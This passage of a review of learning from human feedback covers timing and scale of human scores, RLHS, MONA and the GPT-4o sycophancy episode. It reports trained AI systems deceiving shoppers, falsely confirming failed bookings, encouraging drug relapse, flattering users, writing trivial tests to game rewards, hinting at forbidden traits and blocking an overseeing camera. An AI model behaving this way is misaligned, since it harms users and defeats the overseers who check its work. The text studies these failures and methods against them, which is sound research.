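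2. Try each new score in both groups, and keep it in the one that leaves the two groups farther apart.
3. Label the score positive or negative according to its group.
4. Give it more weight if it lies on the far side of its group from the other one, and less if it lies between them.
5. If it could plausibly belong to either group, exchange the lowest favourable score and the highest unfavourable one.

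If a trainer gives 6 for bad moves and 9 for good ones, an algorithm that counts every score above 5 as praise would treat both as good. STEADY can learn that a 6 from this trainer is criticism.

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The agents received no environment reward; the experimenters used one only to measure performance, on a scale from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on binary answers (p < 0.0003) and 5.12 points higher than those trained on the raw scores minus 5 (p < 0.0001).

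This is good evidence that ordinary people's numerical scores contain useful information that binary answers lose, but weaker evidence that STEADY corrects for drift. The algorithm never discards old scores, so it adapts slowly when someone's standard changes. A simpler method that compared each score with the average of the latest 20 should have adapted faster, but its agents did worse than STEADY's by 6.07 points, the largest gap of all. That method has to label some moves bad even in a run of good ones. The website also waited for an answer after every clip, so the experiment removed delayed and missing feedback and tested only the problem of scale.

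### Continuous scores as dense reward

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) provide the best recent evidence for using human scores as reward. They asked 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm or the tasks to assess how well an agent was doing. The trainers moved a mouse pointer up and down a window while they watched, which produced a score between −1 and 1 at every step. Feedback was therefore never missing, but a distracted trainer who left the pointer in one place would produce the same scores as one with a steady opinion.

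The software also allowed for delay in a simple way, by moving all scores one second earlier in two maze games and two seconds earlier in Bowling. The researchers chose these shifts based on their own trials. In one maze game the agent searched for treasure, and in the other it chased an opponent. In both, it saw only images and had a limited view of the maze.

Each person gave up to ten minutes of feedback per game. In the mazes, agents guided by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than the same algorithm without human feedback, and reached that algorithm's level in half the time. The average over all 50 trainers was also well above that of the algorithm without feedback. In Bowling there was little difference.

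GUIDE's learner had a discount factor of 0.99 and the maze tasks were episodic, a combination that led to endless circling in Knox and Stone's experiments. But GUIDE added the human scores to an environment reward of −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the treasure or catching the opponent. A human score could not exceed 1, so even constant praise could at best cancel the penalty for each step, and no loop could earn a net gain.

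GUIDE's success therefore shows that untrained people's scores can speed up learning when a programmed reward already defines the goal, but not that the scores could define the goal themselves. GUIDE clearly beat a version of Deep TAMER in the mazes, but that comparison does not settle the question. The Deep TAMER agent both learned from human scores alone and was a one-step learner, so either difference could explain its weaker results.

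### From scores to comparisons

After the trainer leaves, GUIDE relies on a model of that person's scores, which inherits any drift in them. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reuses the recordings from the same 50 people to build a better model. Each of its five-second windows holds ten samples, and comparing every pair gives 45 comparisons. The sample with the higher score wins, unless the two differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, in which case they tie. The model then learns a reward r that makes these results likely:

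P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If a trainer becomes more generous by the same amount for everything, comparisons within the window don't change, so this drift has no effect. But adding a constant to every r also leaves the formula unchanged, so comparisons cannot be used to find where zero lies. Reward feedback needs that zero point in an episodic task, so it has to come from another source. The agents in these tests had already learned from the programmed reward during the human phase.

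Agents trained further with the new models did better than GUIDE's in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people with the best test scores. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt.

A second version takes a vote among the 50 people's models on each comparison and trains a new model on the share of votes. It gave the best results in every game and with both groups of trainers. In the two mazes, it even beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand, based on distance and exploration. Voting works here because everyone wanted the agent to find the treasure or catch the opponent. It would be less useful for an artificial arm, which only has to move in a way that suits its owner.

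## Immediate approval as the reward for language models

A chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the rater has finished reading it, so a score given on the spot belongs to that answer. Language model training therefore avoids most of the timing problems that arise with robots. The condition listed earlier that is most likely to fail here is that the trainer can see whatever makes a step good or bad. Raters score advice about a purchase or a quarrel before anyone has followed it, so they can't see how it turns out.

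### One answer, one score

In the usual set-up, the state is the prompt x, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and the action is the complete answer y. The model writes the answer, one score arrives, and the episode is over. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The score is r(x,y), and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The second term keeps the model close to π_ref, a reference version of itself, and β sets how strongly. People cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually fit a reward model to a smaller set of human comparisons and use its output as r.

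This objective has no next state, so the return is a single reward, γ has no effect, and Q(x,y) equals r(x,y). A one-step learner and a long-horizon learner would therefore behave identically. Positive loops cannot occur because nothing follows the answer. A generous rater does no harm either, since adding a constant to every answer's score does not change which answer is best.

A designer can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and the learner receives the score with the last token. With γ = 1, every token has the same return, r(x,y). The learner's horizon now includes later tokens in the answer, but still ends with the last one.

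*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole conversation as the episode. The state is the conversation so far, and each reply is an action. The user takes the place of the transition rule, because the user's reaction determines what the model sees next. The whole conversation gets one score, at the end.

For the user, though, the task continues after the last message. Liang and colleagues divide it into a phase in which the user talks to the AI and a later phase in which the user acts, and they define the user's utility as the discounted sum of rewards in the later phase. By this measure, an answer's own task reward is close to zero, and nearly all its value comes from the situation it leads to. A rater who gave strict reward feedback would have almost nothing to report, and would have to predict the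 later rewards to judge whether the answer was helpful.

### Scoring a forecast

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing an answer. Its foresight value is the utility a person expects, given what they believe after reading it. Its hindsight value is the utility expected under a model of the world that the answer cannot influence.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Following Liang and colleagues' measure of utility, buying nothing is worth 0, buying a television without 8K is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable one would be worth 1. After talking to the chatbot, the shopper believes with probability p that television A, the cheapest, has 8K. The forecast for buying it is

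p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If the chatbot truthfully says that no television has 8K, the shopper buys nothing, and both the forecast and the outcome are 0. If it falsely claims that A has 8K and p rises to 0.9, the forecast is 0.8 but the outcome is −1. Ratings based on the forecast will therefore train the chatbot to make the false claim, while ratings given after the shopper has unpacked the television will train it to tell the truth.

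This can happen even to a careful shopper, because 0.8 is the right forecast for someone with that belief. But the chatbot's answer produced the belief. A model can therefore raise its score either by improving the outcome or by making the person more optimistic, and the rating does not distinguish the two.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The shopping chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. It compared pairs of conversations either right after the purchase decision or after learning more about how the purchase had turned out. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

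Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied with the chatbots but left them worse off. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a Llama-2-7B chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. When the same model was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, did less damage with immediate ratings, and utility was −0.51. This fits the explanation that training favors answers that inflate the forecast, because PPO keeps generating new answers and has more chances to find such ones.

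The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, all participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
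| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row may matter most to a developer. A company that compared the two chatbots by asking customers for immediate feedback would have found almost no difference between them.

The study shows that immediate ratings can cause this failure, but not how often this happens in practice. The chatbot was the customer's only source of information about the features, which made deception unusually easy. Participants shopped to meet a requirement that the experimenters had assigned, and chose their questions from a short list with prepared answers. People tested the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied all the ratings used in training.

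Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues' method, RLHS, has a language model simulate them before the rater gives a score. The simulation need not be very accurate. PPO still produced a positive utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. Errors in the simulation matter less than errors in the rater's beliefs because the chatbot cannot cause simulation errors through what it tells the customer. It could still learn to exploit existing errors. For example, if the simulator always overestimated how long cheap laptops last, training would favour recommending them.

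The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N further steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit falls from 9 with no further steps to 1.1 with 20. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 99 to 81. A short look ahead therefore guarantees little about advice whose effects take a long time to appear, such as career advice.

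### Feedback from the people being advised

A paid rater usually judges an answer written for someone else. Developers can also train on feedback from users, which is free and plentiful, but the model's input then includes information about the person who will score the answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists users' short-sightedness as one reason their feedback can reward harmful behaviour. Users may approve of an answer before its bad effects appear.

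They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, updated it towards the answers with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, and repeated the process. Conversations had one or two steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

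- In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users to act on harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs again.
- As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

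The booking assistant is the clearest case of a trainer who lacks the information needed to judge an action. Users never saw the tool's error message, so a false confirmation looked the same to them as a successful booking.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the rest. A small share offers little protection because what the model knows about the user is part of the state, and the best answer in one state does not depend on the scores in another. With fewer such users, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but the same answer still scores best with them.

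Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training mix. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

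These users were simulated, and the researchers prompted them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers concede that one setting was unrealistic, because its users had a good experience after doing the harmful thing. The results therefore show what a model will learn if some users give such feedback. They don't show whether real users do, but OpenAI soon had some evidence on that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

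On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that matches the one-score set-up. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

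An added signal can change which answer earns the higher total reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 less than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.8 more on thumbs ratings. The flattering answer earns the higher total once the weight on thumbs ratings exceeds 0.5/0.8, or about 63 per cent, of the weight on the primary signal.

Immediate user approval influenced the testing of the update as well as its training. Most of OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. Liang and colleagues' shopping study suggests why relying on immediate approval in testing can fail, since customers rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until they learned the outcome.

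The episode does not prove that thumbs data caused the problem, because the update also changed how memory was handled and brought in newer data. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted more directly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

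### What real users approve of

Later studies tested directly whether people approve of answers that may harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

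In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

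Ratings were lower when users had noticed a bad outcome. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. The share stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. This fits the idea that people rate a response by how they expect it to turn out, and revise their judgment only when they see the result.

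The comparison is somewhat biased because Sharma and colleagues often identified regretted actions by expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They also do not know how the same users would have rated a better answer. Severe potential to distort beliefs was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

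A trained model need not fully reproduce a bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, then used a preference model to select among them. Developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its selections did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so it neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it.

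### MONA: a far-sighted overseer and a short-sighted learner

These failures occur because raters cannot see far enough ahead. A model that works in several steps may also learn to plan further ahead than its overseer can follow. It may find a plan in which every step looks acceptable but the whole earns its reward by cheating. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA to prevent this.

A step in MONA ends when the model receives a reward or a response that it can react to, so one turn of a conversation is a natural choice. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

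R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. MONA favours the action with the highest

R(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer's judgment replaces the value that the algorithm would have learned from later rewards. In cell A of the two-cell corridor, an overseer who knew the way would give 9 for going right and 7.2 for bumping against the wall. After subtracting 1 for the step, the totals are the familiar 8 and 6.2, so the agent goes right without learning anything about the goal.

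TAMER also relies on the trainer's foresight, but mainly because this makes learning simple. Farquhar and colleagues rely on it for safety. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

In one experiment on MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the model's code will pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours trivial tests, by 2 to 1.6. If the overseer gives thorough tests an extra 0.2, trivial tests still score higher, by 2 to 1.8. Under MONA, the score for the code does not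 affect the choice of tests, so the extra 0.2 makes thorough tests the better choice.

In one experiment, ordinary training led a model to write overly simple tests. Its code earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, but MONA did not.

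The grid-world test used a camera that ended the episode when it detected a box falling into a hole. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

The researchers designed all three tasks to include a tempting way to cheat, and the two language tasks had only two steps. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive that models follow under ordinary training, but they don't measure how common such incentives are elsewhere.

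### The limit of the overseer's foresight

A model trained with MONA can learn a long-term plan only if the overseer can see the merit of each step. Recognising a good move is often easier than finding one, so the model can still learn plans that the overseer could not have invented. But the requirement rules out good plans that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a mistake until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer would not have approved it.

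Reward feedback instead leaves the learner to plan ahead, so it can find good plans that would surprise the rater, but also plans that exploit an error in the reward. Because of the loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, but propose it for future ones whose plans people may be unable to check.

MONA also does not solve the television example. A false claim that inflates the forecast takes only one step, and the model still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for that step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is why MONA cannot prevent sycophancy.

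An imperfect overseer may also reduce performance more than the original experiments suggest. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the published results from a neural-network version of the grid world, where the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and the MONA agent in none. Heath then replaced the exact approval scores with predictions from simple learned models. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with exact approval. Heath's experiments were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

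### Should the overseer see the outcome?

Liang and colleagues want raters to see what an answer led to. Farquhar and colleagues argue against this for future superhuman models, because feedback based on outcomes can bring back cheating over several steps. In one version of their loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval score. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved the frozen copy's decisions.

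The two studies differ in which measurement is unreliable. In the shopping task, the customer's forecast depends on what the chatbot says, but the outcome is a fact about the product, so showing the outcome gives the rater better information. In the loan task, the outcome rewards forbidden behaviour, because the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Hindsight should help when the model can influence the forecast but not the outcome measure, and do harm when the model can exploit the outcome measure. Many real tasks, such as giving financial advice over several months, could have both weaknesses, and neither study tested that combination.

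### Training on longer interactions

Several papers from 2026 argue that developers still rely too much on immediate judgments. *Position* (2026) argues that preference labels from a single session favour agreement and reassurance over answers that would help the user more in the long run. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends collecting people's judgments again later, because their view of an answer may change with experience. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, and asks developers to state whose welfare they are optimising and over what period.

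Experiments have so far extended the learner's horizon more than the rater's. Suh and colleagues trained small assistants on simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Language models that had been given the user's goal scored each conversation once, at the end. When an ordinary language model played the user in training, 283 human participants preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58 per cent. A learner that plans over a conversation therefore needs a realistic model of how people respond. The two trained assistants differed only in the simulated user, so comparing them does not show how much the longer horizon contributed. The scores also did not take into account what a user later did with the advice.

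A single score at the end of a conversation gives the model little information about which reply was responsible for it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives a separate reward for each turn from the final outcome, and reports better results than training on the final score alone. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such rewards from MONA because they would reward a turn for what it led to, whether or not an overseer could have seen in advance why it was a good idea.
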